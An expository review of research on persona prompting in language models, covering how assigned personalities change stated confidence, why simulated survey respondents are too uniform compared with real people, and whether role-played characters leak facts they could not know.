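Psychologists associate extraversion with overconfidence, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and self-doubt) with underconfidence. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, looked for similar patterns in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-v3. Each model judged a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then rated its confidence in that judgement from 0 to 100. It did this with no personality, and with a high and a low version of each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A judgement counted as right if it matched the human label.

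The researchers used two scores, for which higher is better. One is 1 minus the average confidence on wrong judgements, so it rewards a model for avoiding overconfidence. The other is the average confidence on right judgements. They also combined the two in a harmonic mean. The clearest results, compared with no personality, were:

| Personality | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Low conscientiousness | Less overconfidence and a better combined score | All five, in all 24 tests |
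| High neuroticism | Less overconfidence, but also less confidence when right | All except DeepSeek-v3 |
| High conscientiousness | More confidence when right, but poorer control of overconfidence | GPT-4o and both Llama models |
| High extraversion | More overconfidence | Clear only in Llama 3 70B |

The neuroticism result fits the stereotype, but the prompt had told the model to "mention your fears or doubts", so the lower confidence may only show that the model followed the instruction. The low-conscientiousness result is better evidence, because its prompt described a relaxed person who forgets tasks and didn't mention confidence. The extraversion prompt described someone who speaks "with enthusiasm and confidence", but it had no clear effect on overconfidence in four of the five models.

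Chen and colleagues conclude that low conscientiousness gave the best overall calibration. Their combined score can't establish this. If a model states the same confidence $c$ for every judgement, the two scores are $1-c$ and $c$, and their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{2c(1-c)}{(1-c)+c} = 2c(1-c).$$

This score is highest at $c=0.5$, however accurate the model is. A judge who is right 90% of the time and always says 90% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.18. The same judge would score 0.50 by saying 50% every time. The careless persona's better scores may therefore mean only that it was less sure of everything.

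### Roles that also change the answers

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, personality changed the models' judgements as well as their confidence. Low agreeableness brought all five models closer to the human labels. For DeepSeek-v3 with step-by-step reasoning, agreement beyond chance rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on one of the three collections of queries. Xu and colleagues' finding that personas leave accuracy unchanged therefore does not hold in general.

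Other studies also found mixed effects of personas on accuracy. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models towards a "feeling" or a "thinking" personality, and 22 of 24 accuracy scores on standard benchmarks moved by less than 1.2 percentage points. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no difference, while irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently made answers worse, even in the largest models. If a persona lowers accuracy but doesn't change stated confidence, the model will look more overconfident in that role even if the role's stereotype has no effect on how sure it sounds.

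It is also unclear how sure a stereotypical expert should sound. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles encouraged more cautious language. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with and without personas and found that personas added expert depth, but also more specific, unsupported claims about the world. Real experts know more than laypeople and may also hedge more, so a believer in the stereotype view could explain either result afterwards. To test the view properly, researchers would have to measure how sure experts sound in ordinary text and predict the model's confidence from that.

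### The confident GPT and the cautious GPT

Xiong and colleagues tried to change confidence more directly, by beginning a prompt with "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". They had a 2023 version of ChatGPT reason step by step before it gave an answer and a confidence. The two prompts produced almost the same distribution of stated confidence. The expected calibration error was 0.274 with the confident prompt and 0.281 with the cautious one, so the cautious prompt gave, if anything, slightly worse calibration. Discrimination was poor with both, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.59. Personas also made no difference in the Taiwan wargame.

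The descriptions may explain some of the difference from Xu and colleagues' results. A physics expert is a familiar kind of person with known abilities, whereas "a cautious GPT" is still an AI model, and training text has few examples of how a cautious GPT would write. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A description of a careless person lowered confidence without using the word, while including "confidence" in the extravert's description had little effect.

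The models differ too, but that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's own estimates changed with the persona's expertise but hardly at all with its gender or age.

How confidence was measured probably matters most. The confident GPT was right 71.0% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, a calibration error of 0.274 puts its average stated confidence at about 98%, so the word "confident" could hardly have raised it. The word "cautious" could have lowered it substantially but didn't. But the model stated its confidence after reasoning to an answer, when it had more to go on than a single adjective. Xu and colleagues asked for an estimate before the model answered, and in the expertise experiment they asked about a described person's ability, which encourages the model to use whatever it associates with experts and laymen. They didn't ask a model how many questions it could answer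 *as* the expert, which would have been a fairer comparison with the confident GPT.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence can also change when the same request is reworded, although larger models were more stable. A persona effect is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the effect of rewording the request.

No known study replicates the expertise or personality experiment on models released in 2026. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It asked six frontier models to identify a young author's work. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence nevertheless differed widely and consistently between models. Stated confidence therefore behaved like a trait, as the stereotype view holds,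 but in this experiment it varied with the model and not with an assigned role.

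## The view that models answer for a typical person, and so answer alike

One explanation for why many simulated people give nearly the same answer is that a model gives the answer it predicts for a person with the given profile. Real people who share a profile differ from one another for reasons the profile leaves out. If every simulated 45-year-old nurse from Porto gives the answer predicted for such nurses, the differences among real nurses disappear, although nurses and farmers may still answer differently. A role's stereotype could explain how sure one simulated person sounds, but it doesn't explain why many give nearly the same answer.

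Each of these answers can look reasonable, so the lack of variety becomes apparent only when somebody compares many of them with real people's answers. If 45 of 50 simulated officials choose the same option, their answers may be one guess repeated 45 times, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many real officials would choose that option or whether it is correct.

### A simulated counterpart for each respondent

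To test this view, Suchecki and Florès had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini stand in for 14,000 European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed a country, nine facts about the person's life (such as age, education and household income) and 21 personal values, such as how much following rules mattered to them. The models answered 15 attitude questions on subjects including trust, immigration, religion and climate change. Suchecki and Florès asked each question in a separate call so that a model couldn't use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

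The researchers then used regressions to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, and tested each regression on people it had not been fitted to. The analysis splits the variance of the answers in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid X]\bigr) + E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $X$ is the profile. The first term on the right is variation between profiles, and the second is variation among people who share one. With the variance of the real people's answers set to 1, the averages over the 15 questions were:

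| Source of the answers | Total variance | Explained by the profile | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.872 | 0.617 | 0.255 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.615 | 0.468 | 0.147 |

The profile therefore produces 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Each model's total variance is smaller than the human variance, and the profile explains 69.5% of it for Gemini and 73.1% for GPT-5-mini.

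Survey answers are noisy because people misread questions or answer in a passing mood, which makes them look less predictable than their opinions are. Suchecki and Florès checked how much noise would close the gap in predictability between people and the model. If 30% of the variation in human answers were noise, the profile would explain 0.274 of the remaining variation, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5-mini after a similar correction. For a typical question, noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the human variation before people became as predictable as the model.

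Simulated answers bunch together on some questions and spread widely on others. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between profiles alone produced a variance of about 1.22 in both models, more than the total variance among real people. Simulated people with similar profiles agree too much, while those with different profiles sometimes disagree too much. Answers about interest in politics were heavily bunched. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of its personas and Gemini for 79.7%, compared with 33.2% of real people. One in five real people was not at all interested, but only about one in a thousand simulated people was.

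The answers to different questions are also too closely tied together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_k \lambda_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between the 15 questions. The ratio is 15 if all the questions are unrelated and 1 if all the answers move together. It was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini, so the simulated answers vary along about five effective dimensions where human answers vary along nearly ten.

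The eigenvalues add up to 15 and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations, so the ratio also equals $225/(15+210\,\overline{r^2})$, where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different questions. Solving for $\overline{r^2}$ gives a typical correlation of about 0.20 among real people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. Knowing some of a simulated person's opinions therefore helps much more in guessing the rest than it would with a real person.

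*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports the same pattern in three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among simulated respondents as among real ones, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model tested. They may be partly due to the procedure, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the questions in one call while the other models answered them separately.

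### Why asking again does not bring the individual back

Models answer with some randomness, so a researcher might hope to recover the missing variety by running each persona several times. Suchecki and Florès put every question to GPT-5-mini three times for each of 1,000 personas. In 29.5% of the comparisons between two runs, the answers differed. But the variance between runs was only 0.098 on the human scale, and the variance that real people have beyond their profiles is 0.808:

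$$\frac{0.098}{0.808} \approx 0.12.$$

Rerunning a persona therefore adds too little variation, and it also adds the wrong kind. An answer to one question can be written as

$$Y_{ir} = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_{ir},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is what stays the same about simulated person $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is new in every run $r$. A real nurse who distrusts strangers more than other nurses do will mostly still distrust them next week, so her difference belongs in $u_i$. Asking the model again changes only $\varepsilon_{ir}$. Averaging ten runs cuts the variance of that term from 0.098 to about 0.01, and the average settles on the model's usual answer for the profile.

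Suppose the researcher instead turned up the randomness until it filled the whole gap. If the profile still contributed 0.468 and everything else were noise, two answers from the same simulated person would correlate at only

$$\frac{0.468}{0.468+0.808} \approx 0.37.$$

The population might then look as varied as a real one in a single survey, but its members' answers would keep changing if they were surveyed again. Bang and colleagues observed this when they compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with a panel of Americans who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The Americans' answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. The simulated people's answers did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when the researchers used common remedies such as a higher sampling temperature (which makes the model's choices more random), an instruction to avoid stereotypes, or an invented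 backstory.

### Good averages without individuals

Defenders of simulated respondents also have evidence. Argyle and colleagues (2023), whom Suchecki and Florès cite, found that models given demographic profiles reproduced patterns of attitudes in American surveys, including the American National Election Studies. More recent support comes from semantic similarity rating, a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and a program places the text on a rating scale by comparing it with reference statements.

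Across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, this method ranked the products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability of repeating the human survey. It also produced a realistic spread of ratings. The 90% figure applies to the ranking of products, which can be reliable even if the method can't predict what any one customer would buy.

A simulation can get averages right and individuals wrong because people's personal deviations largely cancel in an average. In the average of 500 people from one country, these deviations contribute a variance of about $0.808/500 = 0.0016$, or a standard deviation of 0.04, so a simulation that omits them all loses almost no accuracy in the average. Suchecki and Florès also cite C. Wang (2026), who analysed the same European survey and found that adding a country to the prompt raised the median correlation with real country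 averages from −0.03 to 0.52 but had no useful effect on the match with individuals.

The averages can still be wrong for other reasons. In the matched experiment, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Simulated people were too supportive of income redistribution and placed too little value on obedience. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's average was 0.56 standard deviations too low and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 too high. Comparisons between groups are therefore safer than estimates of how many people hold an opinion.

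The simulated answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they stood for, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression fitted to other real people and given the same attributes reached 0.44. The difficulty of predicting people's answers from these attributes therefore explains only part of the weak match. The models also used the attributes less well than the regression did.

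Suchecki and Florès compared models' answers with the typical answer, which they estimated as the human answer expected for each profile. The models' answers correlated with it at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. After correcting the average level of each question, they also found the models' answers closer to the expected answer, with mean squared distances of 0.59 and 0.43, compared with 0.81 for people.

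Real people are easy to outperform here, because most of the variation in their answers is personal. A program that gave everybody the overall human average would have a distance of only about 0.2, smaller than either model's, because expected answers differ little between profiles. A model that always gave the expected human answer would have a correlation of 1 with it. The results support the weaker claim that each model answers for its own idea of a typical person, which only partly matches the real one.

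### Where the uniformity could come from

One proposed cause of this uniformity is training by reward. Suchecki and Florès report two relevant findings. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's output less diverse than training on examples alone does. Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained models matched the spread of answers in an American opinion panel better than their post-trained versions did. These findings make reward training a plausible cause of it, as it is of overconfidence. But the matched experiment included no pretrained models, so it can't show how much of the missing variation post-training removed.

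Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) described a "correct answer" effect, in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or almost the same response in every run to several nuanced social science questions, as if each had a right answer. The near-unanimous interest in politics among GPT-5-mini's personas resembles this effect. The effect doesn't explain the responses to the question on obedience, where personas with different values gave very different answers.

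The most direct evidence supports the explanation that models connect each question to the part of the profile closest to it in meaning. On support for income redistribution, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but 14% among real people, whose country mattered most. Averaged over all the questions, personal values accounted for 70% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 37% in people's. If a model's answers to many questions depend on the same few values, they will vary together, which would help explain the low number of dimensions.

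Suchecki and Florès describe this as reliance on a handful of cues, but on any single question the models didn't use fewer cues than people did. The three most important attributes accounted for 60% of the predictable variation in human answers, 54% in Gemini's and 58% in GPT-5-mini's. The models differed from people in which attributes mattered and how strongly.

An experiment gives this account some causal support. For each question, the researchers withheld the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance explained by the profile fell from 0.427 to 0.230, and 53% of answers changed, compared with 29.5% between identical runs. In an earlier run that withheld only the top attribute, the second-ranked one took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. However, the values always came directly before the question, and the researchers never varied the order of the prompt,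 so some of the values' influence may come from their position.

### Audits of whole questionnaires

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has stricter tests than comparing averages. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) applied them to 37 models in *Plausible but Not Valid*. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. For the main comparison, they gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees.

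The simulated employees used less of the rating scale than real employees did. The standard deviation of each respondent's answers across the questionnaire averaged 0.79, compared with 1.19 for real employees. Their answers were also too coherent across subscales that should measure different things. A standard test found pairs of these subscales too similar in 67% of cases in the simulated data, compared with 33% in the human data. A simple classifier could tell simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.99.

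One suggested cause is that a model picks a point on the scale early in a questionnaire and keeps reusing it. That can't explain the European results, where each question was asked in a separate call.

The audit also combined several properties of the data into one similarity score between 0 and 1. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees' answers scored 0.82. This statistical method uses no language model and reproduces how often people choose each answer and how answers correlate. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. Averaging the answers of all the language models gave 0.56, lower than any single model's score, because averaging removed even more of the differences between people.

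Simulated data of this kind can mislead later research. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained regressions on simulated employees to predict performance, then tested them on real employees. The average $R^2$ was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the mean performance for everyone, while regressions trained on real employees reached 0.28. Four of seven indirect effects were significant in the simulated data, but the human data showed none of them.

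Newer models don't seem to be closing the gap. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up audit, extended the comparison to 47 text-generating models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release scored below an earlier one by more than sampling noise in five lines, and scored higher by more than noise in none. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, with 0.51.

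The follow-up also showed that with only 100 people, the combined score can't separate the best models from real respondents. Measured against the 100 main respondents, other groups of 100 real employees averaged 0.79, while the best model reached 0.84. The score for the spread of answers did separate them, since real people reached 0.99 and no language model exceeded 0.90.

### Supplying more about each person

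The most obvious remedy is to tell the model more about the person it is simulating. In the Lithuanian audit, a full profile raised the similarity score by an average of 0.18 compared with no profile. But the score didn't rise steadily as details were added. Gender and age alone gave 0.67, a somewhat longer profile gave 0.61 and the full one gave 0.70. Adding details about changes at the person's workplace produced no measurable gain. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that neither an instruction against bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap.

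Digital twins are a harder test because they may draw on hundreds of a person's earlier answers. In 19 studies that Suchecki and Florès cite, Peng and colleagues (2026) built twins from more than 500 answers per person. These twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic details, and their answers correlated with the real person's at about 0.20. Extra answers can even make the problem worse, since they give the model more material for building a consistent character.

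Interviews have worked better. Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, and these agents predicted each person's other survey answers more accurately than agents given demographic details did. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the agents matched people's answers almost as consistently as people repeated their own. This may be because people mention exceptions and reasons in conversation that a list of attributes leaves out, but the twin studies and the interview study differ in too many ways to show this. Interviewing each person for two hours also removes much of the saving that makes simulation attractive.

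### Adding lasting differences

A researcher who needs a realistic population, rather than copies of particular people, can invent the missing differences between personas. Bang and colleagues do this by adding randomly drawn traits to each persona's demographic and party details. These traits include a level of interest in politics and ratings for six broad values, such as tradition and security. A persona may also be more liberal or more conservative on some issues than others with similar politics. Personas with less interest in politics have more of these exceptions, because political scientists have found that inattentive citizens tend to form their opinions issue by issue.

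The traits stay fixed, so they add to $u_i$ and not to the noise. The method then makes each person more consistent by sharpening the model's answer probabilities:

$$\tilde p_k \propto p_k^{1/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.15.$$

For a question with two options, a 60% probability becomes about 94%. Two independent answers then agree 88% of the time, up from 52%. The 94% makes the character's answers more consistent and does not measure the model's confidence. Finally, the method adjusts the whole population to match published totals, such as the share of Democrats who choose each option.

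With Qwen, the resulting panel changed sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8.1%. Bang and colleagues also compared methods after setting each to 90% of human reliability, so that none could gain by answering randomly. On the ten-day panel, the new method's error in the correlations between answers was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. It therefore removed about half of the alternative's error beyond that human baseline. The new method had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, though on one survey its lead was within sampling noise with both models.

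The content of the added traits matters. When the researchers added hobbies and routines instead of political traits, the error was 2.10. Applying the invented differences to the answer probabilities instead of putting them in the prompt worked almost as well as the full method with Qwen, but hardly helped with Gemma, the other open model. So with some models, most of the benefit comes from statistics that the researcher supplies.

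GPT-6.1 Sol's answer probabilities aren't available, so sharpening was impossible. With that model, the method did better than the alternatives when adjusted to overall totals, but worse when adjusted to totals within each party. Simulated people also overreacted to news stories. The stories moved opinions on the relevant topic by 0.10 standard deviations in real people, 0.64 in Qwen's ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 in the improved ones. All three surveys were American and political, so it is unknown whether similar traits would help with other subjects and populations, such as Portuguese nurses' views of their employer.

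### Asking for a distribution

A model that always gives the most likely answer may still have useful information about the less likely ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of text. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities were much closer to the real frequencies than the single answers derived from them. Drawing one answer at random from each distribution brought the similarity of spread to between 0.83 and 0.96.

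But random drawing made the pattern of correlations between questions less like the human one for every model. For seven of them, the score for this match fell by more than half. The covariance between the answers to two questions $j$ and $k$ splits in the same way as the variance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j,Y_k)=\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(E[Y_j\mid X],E[Y_k\mid X]\bigr)+E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j,Y_k\mid X)\bigr].$$

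If the researcher draws each answer separately, the last term is zero. A real employee who is more engaged than her profile suggests will tend to show it on all the engagement questions, but a simulated employee may get a high answer on one question and a low answer on the next. Separate draws restore the spread on each question, but they don't make each simulated employee's answers consistent with one another.

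The probabilities also did poorly as forecasts of individuals. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored them with the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the actual answer on the scale. Every decision model did worse than a forecast that ignored the profile and used the other employees' answer frequencies. Even a regression fitted to real people improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. Such a profile contains little information about how one person will answer, so a calibrated forecast for an individual should spread its probability widely across the possible answers.

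### Correcting with a small human sample

A modest number of real answers can correct an error in the average. With 100 randomly chosen people, the standard error of an average is 0.1 standard deviations, well below the shifts of 0.44 and 0.50 in the European experiment. Suchecki and Florès describe a method by Leng, Sang and Agarwal (2026) that combines the output of several prompts and models, weighted so that the total matches a human benchmark.

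Matching the human totals for each question doesn't restore the relations between answers to different questions. After Bang and colleagues adjusted ordinary personas to the correct totals, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were still more correlated than real people's, by a factor of 1.54 with Qwen and 2.43 with Gemma. Adjusting within each party fixed the gap between parties, but the correlations were still too far from the human ones. These corrections move personas' answers up or down the scale one question at a time, so they can't supply individual differences that persist across questions.

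A small human sample may also make the language model unnecessary. In the Lithuanian audit, data from 163 real people were enough for a copula to match the best of 37 models. But a copula can't predict answers to a question that nobody has asked real people, so simulation has the most to offer for new questions, where there are no human answers to check it against.

### "Don't know" answers

Some real respondents have no opinion, or won't give one, and a faithful simulation should include them. For 12,442 of the 14,000 people in the European experiment, the person and both models gave usable answers to all 15 questions. The two models together failed to give a usable answer only 19 times. So at least 1,539 of the real people, or 11%, gave no usable answer to at least one question, because they said "don't know", refused or had some other reason.

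The evidence doesn't show that models never give a "no opinion" answer. Suchecki and Florès listed only substantive options and told the models to return one of them with no further text. Bang and colleagues read only the probabilities of the listed options, and decision models can't refuse. No known audit offers the same "don't know" option to people and to their simulated counterparts and compares how often each group chooses it, so whether models use it as people do is unknown.

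The experiment that withheld attributes suggests that a model's answers become more alike when it knows less about the people it simulates. Deleting three facts from a profile doesn't change real people's opinions, so if simulated answers were draws from the people who fit each profile, the total variance would stay the same and some of it would move from the explained part to the unexplained part. In GPT-5-mini, the explained variance fell by 0.197, but the unexplained variance rose by only 0.012, from 0.186 to 0.198. The most common answer to each question rose from 45% of responses to 55% on average.

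## Whether a doubt spoken in role belongs to the character or to the model

If a simulated person answers "I don't know", this may mean that the character lacks the information or that the model does. An estimate such as "about 20%" has the same ambiguity, which affects what counts as an error. On one view, a good simulation reproduces the character's ignorance, mistakes and overconfidence, so a simulated NATO official who is as overconfident as the real ones is a success. On the other view, users must be able to learn what the model itself would estimate, because they may act on what a simulated official tells them.

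Treating a doubt as the character's suits an instructor running an exercise, who may want simulated advisers with realistic blind spots. An analyst who consults the same advisers about a real crisis needs the best forecast the model can give, so the doubt should be the model's own. The two views conflict when both people have to use the same stated probability.

### The role-play account of dialogue

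*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can generate any number of characters, or simulacra. On this account, a simulated character can have beliefs and goals as a character in a play does, but the simulator has none of its own. The helpful AI assistant is also one of these characters. If this is right, there is no sincere speaker behind a character who expresses doubt, and when the assistant says "I am not sure", that is also part of a role.

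They illustrate the account with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout, but a model doesn't choose one at the start unless it writes it down in hidden reasoning. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the player regenerates the final reply, a different object may appear. A simulated minister's confidence may not be fixed either. If regenerated replies range from 15% to 50%, the 20% that a user sees is one draw from that range.

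The account also covers confident errors. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may state that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues interpret this as the model playing a well-informed person in 2018. In historical role-play, by contrast, the model has learned how events turned out but must write as if from a time when nobody knew.

One proposed test is to regenerate a false answer many times to find out where it came from. Invented answers will vary widely, while an error stored in the weights will recur. A deceptive character's answer may also be stable, but it should change with what the listener already knows. The test is less useful when the answer is "I don't know", which can be equally stable whether the model lacks the fact or is withholding it in role.

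Shanahan and colleagues wrote about pretrained models, and they warn that fine-tuning may blur the line between simulator and character. The second view doesn't require a model to have literal beliefs. "What the model knows" can mean what it answers correctly outside the role, and "its own confidence" can mean the probability it gives there.

### A minister in July 1914

Suppose a model plays a European foreign minister on 24 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia. A user asks how likely a general war is within a month, and the minister answers 20%. Everything in this example is invented except the historical events.

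To judge the minister, we should ask what the telegrams on his desk supported. Say that historians who use only those telegrams settle on 30%. To judge the model's own forecast, we have to count everything it has learned, including that the war broke out, so its own probability should be close to 1. The expected Brier score of a reply $q$, $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, depends on whose knowledge sets the probability $p$, so the same reply gets two scores:

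$$\text{minister's knowledge: } (0.2-0.3)^2 + 0.3\times 0.7 = 0.22,$$

$$\text{model's knowledge: } (0.2-1)^2 + 0 = 0.64.$$

By the minister's knowledge, the reply is within 0.01 of the best possible score. By the model's, it is much worse than saying 50%. Other replies would give:

| Reply in role | Score on the minister's knowledge | Score on the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.90 |
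| 20% | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.003 |

If the real minister's letters show that he put the chance at 5%, a faithful imitation should say 5%, even though 20% scores better in both columns. "How sure should the character be?" can therefore mean how sure he was or how sure he should have been, given his evidence. A researcher has to choose one of these meanings before scoring anything.

The 95% reply shows that hindsight can make a bad simulation look like an excellent forecaster. The risk is greatest when researchers test only famous crises that ended in war. A fairer set would include the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, which didn't become a general war. Even with that set, a model could score well by remembering which crises escalated, so good calibration on past events is weak evidence that a simulated minister reasons well from his own information.

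### Overheard facts

A knowledge boundary is the limit of what a character could know at a given point in the story or in history. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models keep to this limit when the prompt contains a fact the character can't know. In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what they said. The model receives the Spanish sentence and a record of which languages the character knows.

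A character might name the right place by luck, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang's measure, net use, is the share of replies that name the scene's own fact minus the share that name the twin's fact. Lucky guesses are equally likely to match either fact, so they cancel out on average.

Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for English speech that the character couldn't hear. The models' misreading of the scenes explains little of this use. In separate calls, Zhang asked the models out of role whether the character could hear and understand the words. For the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, and net use in the correctly answered scenes was still 68.4 points. In one reply, the character denied understanding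 the speech but still gave its topic: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

A second set of experiments added actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. Net use was 60.6 points for the actions and 72.0 for the messages. The hidden facts also affected decisions. When four of the models chose where their character would search, switching the hidden fact from one place to the other changed how often they chose the first place by 49 to 63 points. A simulated minister might likewise order a mobilisation because of something he was never told, without mentioning it.

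The leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in all four main conditions, and still passed on about 99% of the facts their characters were allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for foreign speech with minimal reasoning, but only 3 with more. These results show that models can keep the boundary, though not always reliably. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 when Zhang changed the layout, character sheet, system prompt and question together.

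Zhang suggests that the cause may lie in fiction, where authors often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character missed. Consistent with this, the open-weight models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the same line as the scene's author (76 and 81 points) as when they wrote it as the character (82 and 87). The experiment didn't examine the models' training text or activations, so the explanation remains a guess.

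### Listing what the character knows first

Zhang's list-first prompt tells the model to list only what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. It cut net use of forbidden facts by 64.7% on average, while use of facts that a working translator had made available fell by only 2 points. Its success depends on whether the model keeps the forbidden fact out of the list. Four models that did so almost never used the fact in their answers, but GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

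A program that already tracks what each character can perceive can do the filtering itself. In Zhang's "character view", the program replaces a hidden event with the part the character could observe, such as someone putting an object away. This reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero and slightly increased the use of permitted facts. When the models did their own filtering, they often dropped permitted facts too, and their use of readable private messages fell by 41.2 points.

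The character view also makes the character's ignorance genuine, because the model no longer has the fact. But it needs accurate records of who knows what, and Zhang tested it only on short scenes with one hidden fact each. It also can't hide facts the model learned in training, such as the outbreak of war in 1914, because deleting them from the prompt doesn't remove them from the weights.

### Recognising a boundary and obeying it

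*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge stored in the model's weights, using a benchmark of 40 real and fictional characters from English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. For instance, a model playing Shakespeare has to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate run, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her chess. The correct option is "I cannot answer that question".

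| Model | Recognised the boundary | Declined to answer | Recognised it but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

Every model answered after recognising the boundary more often than it answered without recognising it, but the type of question mattered greatly. GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary and answered anyway in only 4.5% of cases about modern things such as smartphones, but in 87.8% of cases about people and characters from outside the role's world. The model may have learned that a historical figure should be puzzled by a smartphone without learning a general rule about what the figure could know.

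Han and colleagues conclude that many of these failures are "parametric overrides", in which a model has the fact in its weights and fails to suppress it. To verify this, they asked the model the same question while it played Beth Harmon herself. Their data support the conclusion well for GPT-5.5. On questions about other people, it violated a boundary it had recognised about 643 times, and 510 of these violations were verified overrides. For GPT-4o, about 47 of 571 were. GPT-4o picked a false answer in most of its violations, so when it played Shakespeare it was usually making something up, not revealing a fact stored in its weights.

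The wording of the test may also have encouraged the model to answer. The prompt included instructions to select "the correct answer" and to choose what the character would most likely say. For Shakespeare and Beth Harmon, these instructions lead to different options, and a model that followed the first would count as violating the boundary.

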